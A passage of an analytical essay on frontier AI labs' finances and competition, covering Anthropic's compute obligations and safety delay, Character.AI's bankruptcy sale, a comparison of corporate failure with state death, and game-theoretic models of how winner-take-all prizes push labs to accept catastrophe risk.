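In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace, and was preparing to sell shares. A leader could gain from a rule that kept every company in its present position. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police it. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, although their companies were behind. Their response counts a little against the idea that pacing would serve only the leader, but praising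 the essay did not commit them to slowing down.

Karpf also mentions that Anthropic boasted of a potential $30 trillion market. If the figure means yearly sales, 1 percent of it would be $300 billion, more than four times what Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. In a market that large, a runner-up could do well. Anthropic thus seems to have told investors of an almost unlimited opportunity while warning them, if Mowshowitz is right, that it would lose without self-improving AI. Both claims could be true, but both also serve the company, since a big market attracts buyers and a full list of risks protects it from lawsuits.

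By autumn 2026 the labs also had reasons to play down their fears. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An executive who privately expected second place to ruin the company would be reluctant to tell people about to buy its shares, so the absence of public alarm is also weak evidence of what executives believe.

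### A six-week delay

A company's sacrifices are harder to explain away. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

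Managers who thought that falling behind even briefly would destroy the company would not have chosen this delay. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that it was willing to go somewhat further alone. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The November decision is a better test than this general claim because outsiders can see whether the company keeps to it.

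The sacrifice may be small, however. Anthropic can keep selling its current models during the delay, and its share sale had just brought in plenty of cash. If its unreleased models are ahead of its rivals', it might still be ahead after six weeks. It was also under pressure from protesters and from safety researchers who had broken with the company, and it needs to keep employees who joined because of its reputation for caution.

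Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any lab uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this on its own for only 14 days. There may be practical reasons to start with a short trial, but the difference is what one would expect if Anthropic can tolerate a short delay and fears a long one.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the news. If shareholders had thought that a six-week delay could be fatal to the company, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the company had something remarkable that called for caution.

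The most useful evidence would be the forecasts that managers show their own boards. If a lab's plan for finishing third is to cut costs and stay in business, its managers don't think losing is fatal, whatever they say elsewhere. If the forecasts include no such plan, or show lenders pulling out within a year, the fear is probably real. Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public, as Musk's did with the founders' emails. It would also help to know whether executives still talked about survival when they weren't raising money or asking a government for favours.

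The leaders of Meta, Google and Microsoft probably don't believe that losing would end their companies. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe they have to keep up with the best, and OpenAI's were alarmed enough by a rival's model to delay other projects. But no public document shows that either group expects second place to be fatal.

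## Is falling behind for a company like defeat for a state?

Whether falling behind would end an AI company depends on how much it has promised to pay, how soon, and how much money it has in reserve. But even if the company collapses, its people suffer far less than the people of conquered states often have.

### Bills that don't shrink with sales

A lab has to reserve computing power a year or two in advance, because data centres take that long to build. It turns customers away if it reserves too little and pays for machines that bring in no money if it reserves too much.

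On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Amodei gave an extreme example. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If he assumed this growth would continue, he could order $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He said that because of this risk, he bought less computing than his hopes for the technology might justify.

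A mistake of this kind can ruin a company even in a market with several winners. Suppose three labs share a market worth $400 billion a year, with 50 percent going to the first, 30 to the second and 20 to the third. Each spends a quarter of its revenue on staff and other costs and has the rest for computing. All three expected to come first, so each signed contracts for $140 billion of computing a year. The leader has $150 billion to pay for it and makes a $10 billion profit. The second lab has $90 billion and loses $50 billion a year. If it had ordered $80 billion of computing, it would also have made a $10 billion profit.

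The second lab fails because it bought as much computing as a winner would need, even though the market had room for both labs. Winner-take-all expectations make this mistake more likely, since managers who see no value in second place have little reason to prepare for it. Amodei, at least, doesn't seem to be planning for a single winner. He told the podcast's host that he expected three or perhaps four companies to share the AI market, as a few companies do in cloud computing.

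Labs can use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, so a lab that loses customers and is left with too many chips can use the idle ones to train a better model. That model may win the customers back if the lab's money lasts long enough.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's commitments grew again shortly before it sold its shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations on 10 November, mostly for computing. That is about thirteen times what it earns in a year at its third-quarter rate, but the bills are spread very unevenly:

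- $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- Another $380.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which is about $117 billion a year.
- Nearly all the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, which is about $30 billion a year.

The years from late 2027 to 2030 are therefore the most dangerous.

Much of this spending is hard to escape. Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and must pay as they deliver the capacity, even if it goes unused, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

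Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, and that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. That is less than a sixth of what it owes in the first year alone.

The table below gives a rough estimate of how long the company could last if it stopped growing. The $131 billion it held in October and the $81.3 billion from its share sale come to about $212 billion. The true figure may be lower, because existing shareholders may have sold some of the shares and kept the money. By Zinner's figures, Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at $3.9 billion, or 24 percent of revenue, which leaves about a fifth for everything else. The table allows a quarter of revenue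 for everything else, spreads the bills evenly within each period, and assumes no further loans or investment.

Anthropic can also cancel one large contract. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing, at about $3.1 billion a month, but after March 2027 either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If the $900.9 billion includes that contract in full, cancelling as early as possible would save Anthropic roughly $74 billion by mid-2029.

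| Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 | It keeps every contract | It cancels SpaceXAI's |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion a year (no growth) | Money runs out in the second half of 2030 | About $50 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| $34 billion a year (sales halve) | Money runs out in mid-2029 | Money runs out in the first half of 2030 |

Even if Anthropic lost half its sales at once and never recovered them, it could pay its bills for more than two years. That estimate is somewhat high, because staff costs wouldn't fall as quickly as sales. But two years is a long time in an industry where the lead has changed twice within a few months, and the company could use that time to improve its models or renegotiate its contracts.

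Anthropic would need revenue of about $156 billion, or 2.3 times its third-quarter rate, to cover bills of $117 billion a year without drawing on its savings. That is a modest target for a company that had just grown twelvefold in a year, although Anthropic expects its growth to slow, according to the prospectus Kahn quotes.

Anthropic can't count on its suppliers for help if sales disappoint. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends on progress in delivering computing capacity.

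### Which of the others could fail?

OpenAI has less room for error. At the end of March 2026 it held more than $73 billion and expected to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on figures OpenAI gave its shareholders. By the end of March it had already used $3.7 billion of the 2026 total. If it raised no more money and its forecasts were right, it would run out towards the end of 2027.

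OpenAI plans to raise much more. A company presentation from July, which Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, projects that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI will spend $278 billion more than it takes in. After using the money it held in March, it would still need about $200 billion from investors or lenders. OpenAI expects revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies, estimates that the annual outflow will peak in 2028 at nearly $110 billion.

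Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that in March OpenAI had no debt, but had promised about $665 billion in future purchases, which don't count as debt. Without debt, OpenAI had no lender who could demand early repayment. But it depends on investors every year even if everything goes to plan, so a run of disappointing models could threaten it sooner than the same run would threaten Anthropic.

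OpenAI could save money by doing less research. In the first quarter it made about $2.2 billion from selling access to its models, after the cost of running them, and spent $8.6 billion on research and development. But cutting research would help only briefly. Amodei argued on the podcast that a lab that served its existing models and never trained another would soon fall behind and have no demand.

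SpaceXAI is unusually protected because its parent, SpaceX, rents data centres to its competitors. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Verdict, and by autumn the two had agreed on much larger payments. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX expects to sign more such contracts and says it still has enough capacity for its own models. If those models fall behind, SpaceX can rent more of its machines to whoever is ahead. But its largest known tenant can leave on short notice. SpaceX also raised about $75 billion in June and was worth close to $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it could support a losing lab for a long time.

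Google and Meta can support themselves with advertising revenue. Of the five American companies, then, only OpenAI and Anthropic could plausibly go bankrupt soon after falling behind, and Anthropic would probably have years to prevent bankruptcy.

### What happened to Character.AI

No frontier lab has gone bankrupt, but Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play fictional characters, did in October 2026. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired the founders back. When it went bankrupt, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

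Character.AI lost its founders and faced investigations and lawsuits over claims that its chatbots had driven children to self-harm and suicide, so competition alone does not explain its failure. The case is therefore weak evidence of how likely a frontier lab is to fail after losing its lead. It is more useful as an example of what happens to an AI company after it fails.

The company filed for protection under Chapter 11, an American procedure that stops creditors from collecting debts while a court supervises what happens to the business. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it asked for bids on substantially all its assets, to be sold "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer would get the app and the models without the old debts, and creditors would seek repayment from the proceeds of the sale.

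Disney made the opening offer of $20 million for some of Character.AI's assets. A new company called Smirks and Pangs then offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. The judge required Character.AI to reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own account. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for its original $20 million. The court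 scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

If the court approves, Character.AI will cease to be an independent company less than three months after filing, but its app will keep running without interruption and adult users will keep their characters and conversations.

Most struggling AI start-ups never reach bankruptcy court because a larger company hires their best people first. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license its models. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf, which made programming tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. In each case the leaders moved to a richer employer, and the company they left lost most of its ambitions.

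### Who bears the loss?

Shareholders come last in a bankruptcy, after everyone the company owes money to. The two winning bids for Character.AI total a little over $52 million. If the company's debts are near the top of the range it estimated, its shareholders will get nothing.

But limited liability means that they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a company is worth A and causes damage D for which it has to pay. Its owners lose the smaller of the two,

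min(A, D).

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If it caused $10 trillion in damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.75 trillion, and the victims, insurers and governments would bear the other $8.25 trillion. Bankruptcy is therefore the worst financial outcome for a shareholder, however much harm the company has done. Most large investors also own shares in other companies, perhaps including the winning lab.

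Lenders can protect themselves too. According to Epoch AI, investors lent roughly $35 billion for the chips that Anthropic will rent, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to support much of that debt under certain conditions if Anthropic stops paying. Other lenders have lent about $15.2 billion for data centres that the company Fluidstack will run for Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying its rent, Google will support those loans, also under certain conditions. If Anthropic failed, part of the loss would therefore fall on Google, one of its main rivals.

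If an AI lab failed, suppliers with unfulfilled contracts would lose future income but still have their machines. If the lab had lost its customers to a rival, the rival would need more computing power and could rent those machines. But if businesses had stopped buying AI, the machines might stand idle and several suppliers could be in trouble at once. A lab's failure is therefore less destructive when it falls behind a rival than when the whole industry slumps.

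Staff lose their jobs and perhaps valuable shares, but competitors are usually eager to hire them. Founders lose more because they lose control of the company, and it often holds most of their wealth. But they can start again. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start another lab, Safe Superintelligence.

Users have no share in the company and little say in what happens to it. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's data, which they said included the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. A user who had confided in a chatbot for years might be more upset by the sale than a shareholder with a small stake, but had no vote on the bankruptcy or the choices that led to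 it.

### Waltz's comparison

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built much of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on a comparison between companies and states. In a market, each company pursues its own interests, and together they create competitive pressure that none of them planned. Companies that make money survive, whatever their managers intended, and others copy them. Waltz thought states were in a similar position because they have no government above them and each has to look after itself. He assumed that states want at least to survive, since they need to survive to achieve anything else. States also copy success, as other powers did when they adopted the victorious Prussian army's staff system.

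Unlike states, companies can rely on a government to enforce contracts, punish theft and limit how they compete. Waltz acknowledged this and said that the comparison between companies and states holds only to the extent that a market leaves companies to look after themselves.

He also thought that companies disappear much more often than states. He asked which would still exist in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states. Almost half a century later, each list has lost one member. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Massey-Ferguson is now only a brand owned by another company.

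Those five companies were giants, however. About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to government statistics. Frontier labs are hard to place in either group. Anthropic, for example, is worth more than almost any other company in the world but is only about five years old.

### How states die

Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, counted the deaths of states in *State Death* (2007). By her definition, a state dies when it formally gives up control of its foreign policy to another state, even if all its people survive. This is close to the definition of corporate death as the end of a company's independence, which makes the two counts easier to compare.

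Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000 had died, 50 of them violently. That death rate, nearly a third, is much higher than Waltz's remark suggests. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival may fear that the other will take the territory first, so a buffer state can die even if it has provoked neither.

Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to an international norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence about seven months later. The norm protects states less reliably than a court protects a company, because it depends on other states being willing to fight. Powerful states also found other ways to control weak ones, such as replacing their governments without changing their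 borders.

Since 1945, the leaders of most states have had less reason to fear conquest than the managers of an ordinary start-up have had to fear bankruptcy. But conquest can be far worse than bankruptcy. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in about five weeks in 1939, and about six million Polish citizens, roughly one in six, died in the war.

### The stakes compared

| | Company | State |
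|---|---|---|
| How often it dies | Often when new; no frontier lab has gone bankrupt | Nearly one in three from 1816 to 2000; rarely by violence since 1945 |
| What its members can lose | Jobs, savings and control of their work | Self-rule, and sometimes homes and lives |
| Who can limit the damage | A bankruptcy court, insurers and diversified investors | Allies, if they choose to help |
| Exit or merger | Staff can leave at any time, and owners can sell | Emigration is hard, and voluntary mergers are rare |
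| Use of force | No legal power to seize a rival or resist a court | Armed forces |

A bankrupt company can ask a court for permission to abandon contracts it can't afford, whereas a defeated government has to hope that the victor will be generous. Suppliers whose contracts are abandoned join the other creditors and claim for their losses. The court's power matters especially for the debts in the earlier calculation, because Anthropic would not have to pay the rest of its $900.9 billion if it went bankrupt. Its suppliers would know this when deciding whether to accept lower payments before a bankruptcy.

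Force can also defeat a state faster than competition can defeat a company. A state may lose everything within weeks, so its leaders may feel they have to arm or attack before they are sure of the danger. A lab's rivals can take its customers only by persuading them to leave. When managers see sales fall, they usually have time to borrow money, change the lab's products or look for a buyer.

Exit matters because people who can leave an organisation don't have to share its fate. Inflection's researchers could join Microsoft and continue doing similar work, but Polish citizens in 1939 had no other Polish state to join. Some state deaths are closer to a corporate merger, but they are exceptions. East Germany, for example, joined West Germany in 1990 after its voters had elected parties that favoured unification.

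### Where the likeness is closest

A founder who identifies with a company's mission can suffer a loss that isn't financial. If another company bought Anthropic and dropped its public benefit purpose, the founders might be very rich and still feel much as a patriot does when a larger neighbour absorbs their country. They could no longer decide how to use what they had built, and some would find this worse than losing their money.

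However, they could take the mission with them, as they did when they left OpenAI. Starting again is harder in 2026 because a competitive lab needs many billions of dollars, but a mission can still outlive its company, whereas a state's independence ends with the state.

Single-product labs are also like vulnerable states in that they have little room to absorb losses. Google can lose chatbot customers and live on advertising while it builds a better model, much as a large country can give up territory and keep fighting. OpenAI has much less to fall back on, because its main product is the one its rivals are attacking. It also can't cut research spending for long without making that product worse. A few bad years could bring it close to collapse, much as one lost campaign can end a small state.

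A government might also make a lab's defeat resemble a national one. If officials decide that their country's security depends on a lab, they may see a foreign rival's victory as a threat to the country. The lab's managers could then feel responsible for much more than their shareholders' money. But such a government would also have a reason to rescue the lab, which would make bankruptcy less likely.

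The United States has not promised such a rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of AI chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and the others would replace any that failed. OpenAI said it had not been asking for a guarantee.

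Sacks's argument works less well for a country with only one important lab. If Mistral, the leading French developer, were about to fail or come under foreign control, French officials would have no equally capable French company to turn to. They might treat its survival as a national interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mainly with one another, so the United States would still have a leading developer if one of them lost to another.

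## When does a winner-take-all prize make a company accept more danger?

The simplest reason to expect a winner-take-all prize to make companies reckless is that a company that gets nothing for second place would be no worse off in a catastrophe than if it lost. If second place were worth something, the company would lose that value in a catastrophe, so it would have a reason to be careful. A little algebra shows how much more danger a company would accept when only first place pays.

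### The largest risk worth taking

As before, let W be the prize for coming first, L the prize for not coming first, and p the company's chance of winning. Suppose the company can hurry, perhaps by testing a new model for less time. Haste raises its chance of winning by d, but brings a chance r of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. If it takes its time, it can expect L + p(W − L). It gains by hurrying if

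(1 − r)[L + (p + d)(W − L)] > L + p(W − L).

Solving for r gives the largest risk worth taking:

r < d(W − L) / [L + (p + d)(W − L)].

The numerator is what the company gains by hurrying. The denominator is what it can expect if it hurries and nothing goes wrong, which is also what a catastrophe would destroy. The table assumes that hurrying raises the company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

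| Contest | First prize | Second prize | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Winner takes most | 60 | 40 | 3.8% |
| Winner takes all, but the company has other business worth 200 | 300 | 200 | 3.8% |
| Large market, same gap | 1,000 | 900 | 1.0% |

In the harshest contest, the company would accept a one-in-six chance of catastrophe for ten extra points. If it also had an advertising business worth 200, it would have much more to lose and would be as cautious as a company in the mild contest.

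When L is zero, the fraction simplifies to d/(p + d), which doesn't depend on W. A company that gets nothing for losing would therefore accept the same risk for a prize of $1 billion as for a prize of $1 trillion. It would accept more risk if it were less likely to win. With prizes of 100 and 0, a company with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept a risk of up to 33 percent to raise its chance by the same ten points, while one with an 80 percent chance would accept at most 11 percent.

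The formula assumes that the company cares only about its average payoff, that it knows the odds, and that its rival doesn't react. It also assumes that a catastrophe would destroy everything the company owns, including the advertising business. Managers who dislike risk would accept less danger than the formula allows, and managers who underestimate r would accept more.

People also have more to lose than their companies do. Suppose a founder faces prizes of 100 and 0 but values her own life and her family's at 1,000. She would risk a catastrophe that killed them only if its chance were below about 0.9 percent. The 16.7 percent figure therefore applies only to someone for whom losing is about as bad as the catastrophe. In this calculation, that is what "existential" competition means. A founder who cared only about the company's mission might feel this way. Shareholders might too, if the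 disaster ruined the company and hurt strangers, because they can't lose more than they invested.

### When the rival can hurry too

The catastrophes that worry AI researchers are a shared hazard, because they would also hit the company's rivals and everyone else. Suppose two labs are evenly matched and each can hurry on the terms above. If one hurries alone, the odds become 60 to 40 in its favor. If both hurry, the odds return to even, as with the shortcut in the first example, but here each lab has added its own chance of catastrophe.

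In an example with two labs, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, and each lab that hurries adds a separate 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If neither hurries, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. A lab that hurries alone raises its chance of winning to 60 percent and can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. Its rival can then expect 0.9 × 40 = 36 by holding back, or 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5 by hurrying too, so it hurries. Both labs can then expect 40.5 instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent. With prizes of 60 and 40, a lab that hurried alone could expect only 46.8, which is less than the 50 it could expect if neither hurried, so neither does.

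| What the labs do | Added risk, prizes of 100 and 0 | Added risk, prizes of 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Each hurries whatever the other does | Below 16.7% | Below 3.8% |
| Each hurries only if the other does | 16.7% to 20% | 3.8% to 4% |
| Each holds back whatever the other does | Above 20% | Above 4% |

Together, the two labs gain nothing by rushing, because one of them wins the first prize however fast they go. Any added risk is therefore too much for the pair, unless getting AI sooner is valuable in itself. People outside the labs would bear most of the damage and have no say in the decision.

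### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical version of this argument. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The paper calls e "enmity", and it works exactly like the prize gap. When e is 1, losing to a team whose AI is safe is as bad as a disaster.

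Suppose the teams know nobody's ability, including their own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ times the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. If µ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50 percent chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions. Five teams have an 80 percent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and a 60 percent chance at 0.5.

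Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their abilities. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own ability. A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader with a close rival if everyone's ability is public. But each team in this model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do.

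### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A lab that goes slowly learns more about safety before it reaches the most dangerous models.

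A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth 1, and one lab also wins a prize worth 3, for a total of 4. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, both because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Waiting a month lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because money later is worth less than money now, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning fall. But the lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it will wait only if the delay reduces the total hazard by three times 2.75 percent,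 or about 8.3 percent. A common rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their odds unchanged and account for all of the danger, so a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough to justify a month's delay.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest continues | 3.1% | – | 33% |
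| Speed no longer affects who wins, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent, if Gan does it first, but only 27 points, or 39 percent, if he removes the hazard externality first. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the effect of every other reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

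If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's figure falls to 69 percent when he removes the contest first and 20 percent when he removes it second, with an average of 44 percent. The hazard externality then matters more than the prize.

Gan takes the 18 months, which are not a prediction, and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly a head start must affect the odds to make them do so, given his other assumptions. The model therefore can't confirm that labs race this hard because of the prize.

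If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't directly comparable with his figure because they don't assume a fast takeoff. In this model, a manager who thought the risk of racing was 10 percent would race even if speed had no effect on who won.

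When Gan keeps the effect of a head start fixed, the size of the prize greatly affects how much danger a company accepts. The table describes each prize by what the winner and a loser end up with.

| Winner's total | Loser's total | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8% | 49% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

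Halving the effect of a head start reduces haste about as much as cutting the winner's total from 4 to 2. Even a large prize causes little haste if arriving early hardly helps a company win it.

One lab can't do much alone. If one slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Making every lab spend 25 percent on safety lowers it only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

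The 69 months are probably too long for real companies. Labs in the model have no bills to pay while they wait, and slower progress costs them only 3 percent of their value a year. A lab with bills as large as Anthropic's could nearly stop improving its models for five years only if customers kept paying for the old ones. Customers might do so if a common rule kept rivals from offering anything better, but Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' decisions.

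### Stopping if the other stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when two such firms would manage to stop.

In the model, developing more powerful technology is dangerous but using existing technology is not, and a firm that stops development can't restart it. If the danger is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm keeps developing regardless of what the other does. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

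One of their examples gives a simple rule for how much danger the firms tolerate. The value of a firm's own technology grows at rate b as the technology improves, and the two firms divide the market according to who is ahead, with a weight w on relative position. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop, at the latest, when the yearly rate of disaster reaches

b + w/2,

taking a year as the unit of time. If b is 0.3 and the firms split the market evenly whoever leads, w is zero and they stop at a rate of 0.3. If w is 1, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8. The total size of the market doesn't appear in the rule, because doubling it doubles both what a firm can gain and what it can lose. In another example, where AI lowers the firms' production costs, a larger existing market makes them stop earlier, since they already earn good profits and gain proportionally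 less from further progress.

This works only if each firm learns quickly when the other stops. Otherwise, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on and the danger continues. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust can have the same effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, they race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop.

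Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, an average measure of how dangerous racing is:

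- **Low hazard**, below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race, and can't keep to a safe pace.
- **Middle hazard**, up to (1 − g)α: the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **High hazard**, above (1 − g)α: keeping to a safe pace is stable, but unconditional racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing together. But if one firm expects the other to race regardless, slowing down until its rival catches up would lower its payoff by about 1.5 percent, so it races too.

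When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, because the market growth from their progress outweighs the added danger to them. Racing still puts everyone else at risk, but an agreement between the firms wouldn't help because neither would want one.

In the middle range, rivalry makes the firms race even though both would prefer to slow down. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the harm that one firm's progress does to the other. If β were zero, the range would not exist. A larger β also lowers the first boundary, so fiercer rivalry gives the firms reason to want a deal at lower levels of danger, but it also makes the deal harder to trust.

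Secrecy makes such deals more fragile. If a firm can hide its internal models for some months, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, as METR has done at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. Such knowledge can reassure a lab by showing that its rival has slowed down, unlike the knowledge in the earlier finding, which makes races more dangerous because a lab that learns a rival is close behind may cut corners. An evaluator who reports on a lab's speed will usually also reveal something about its ability, so the two effects may be hard to separate.

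### Shared ruin and shared prizes

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the racers at all. Suppose the first of two players to deploy a powerful AI wins a prize of 50 if the AI is safe, which has a chance of 80 percent. Deploying costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each player 200. The leader can expect

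0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10.

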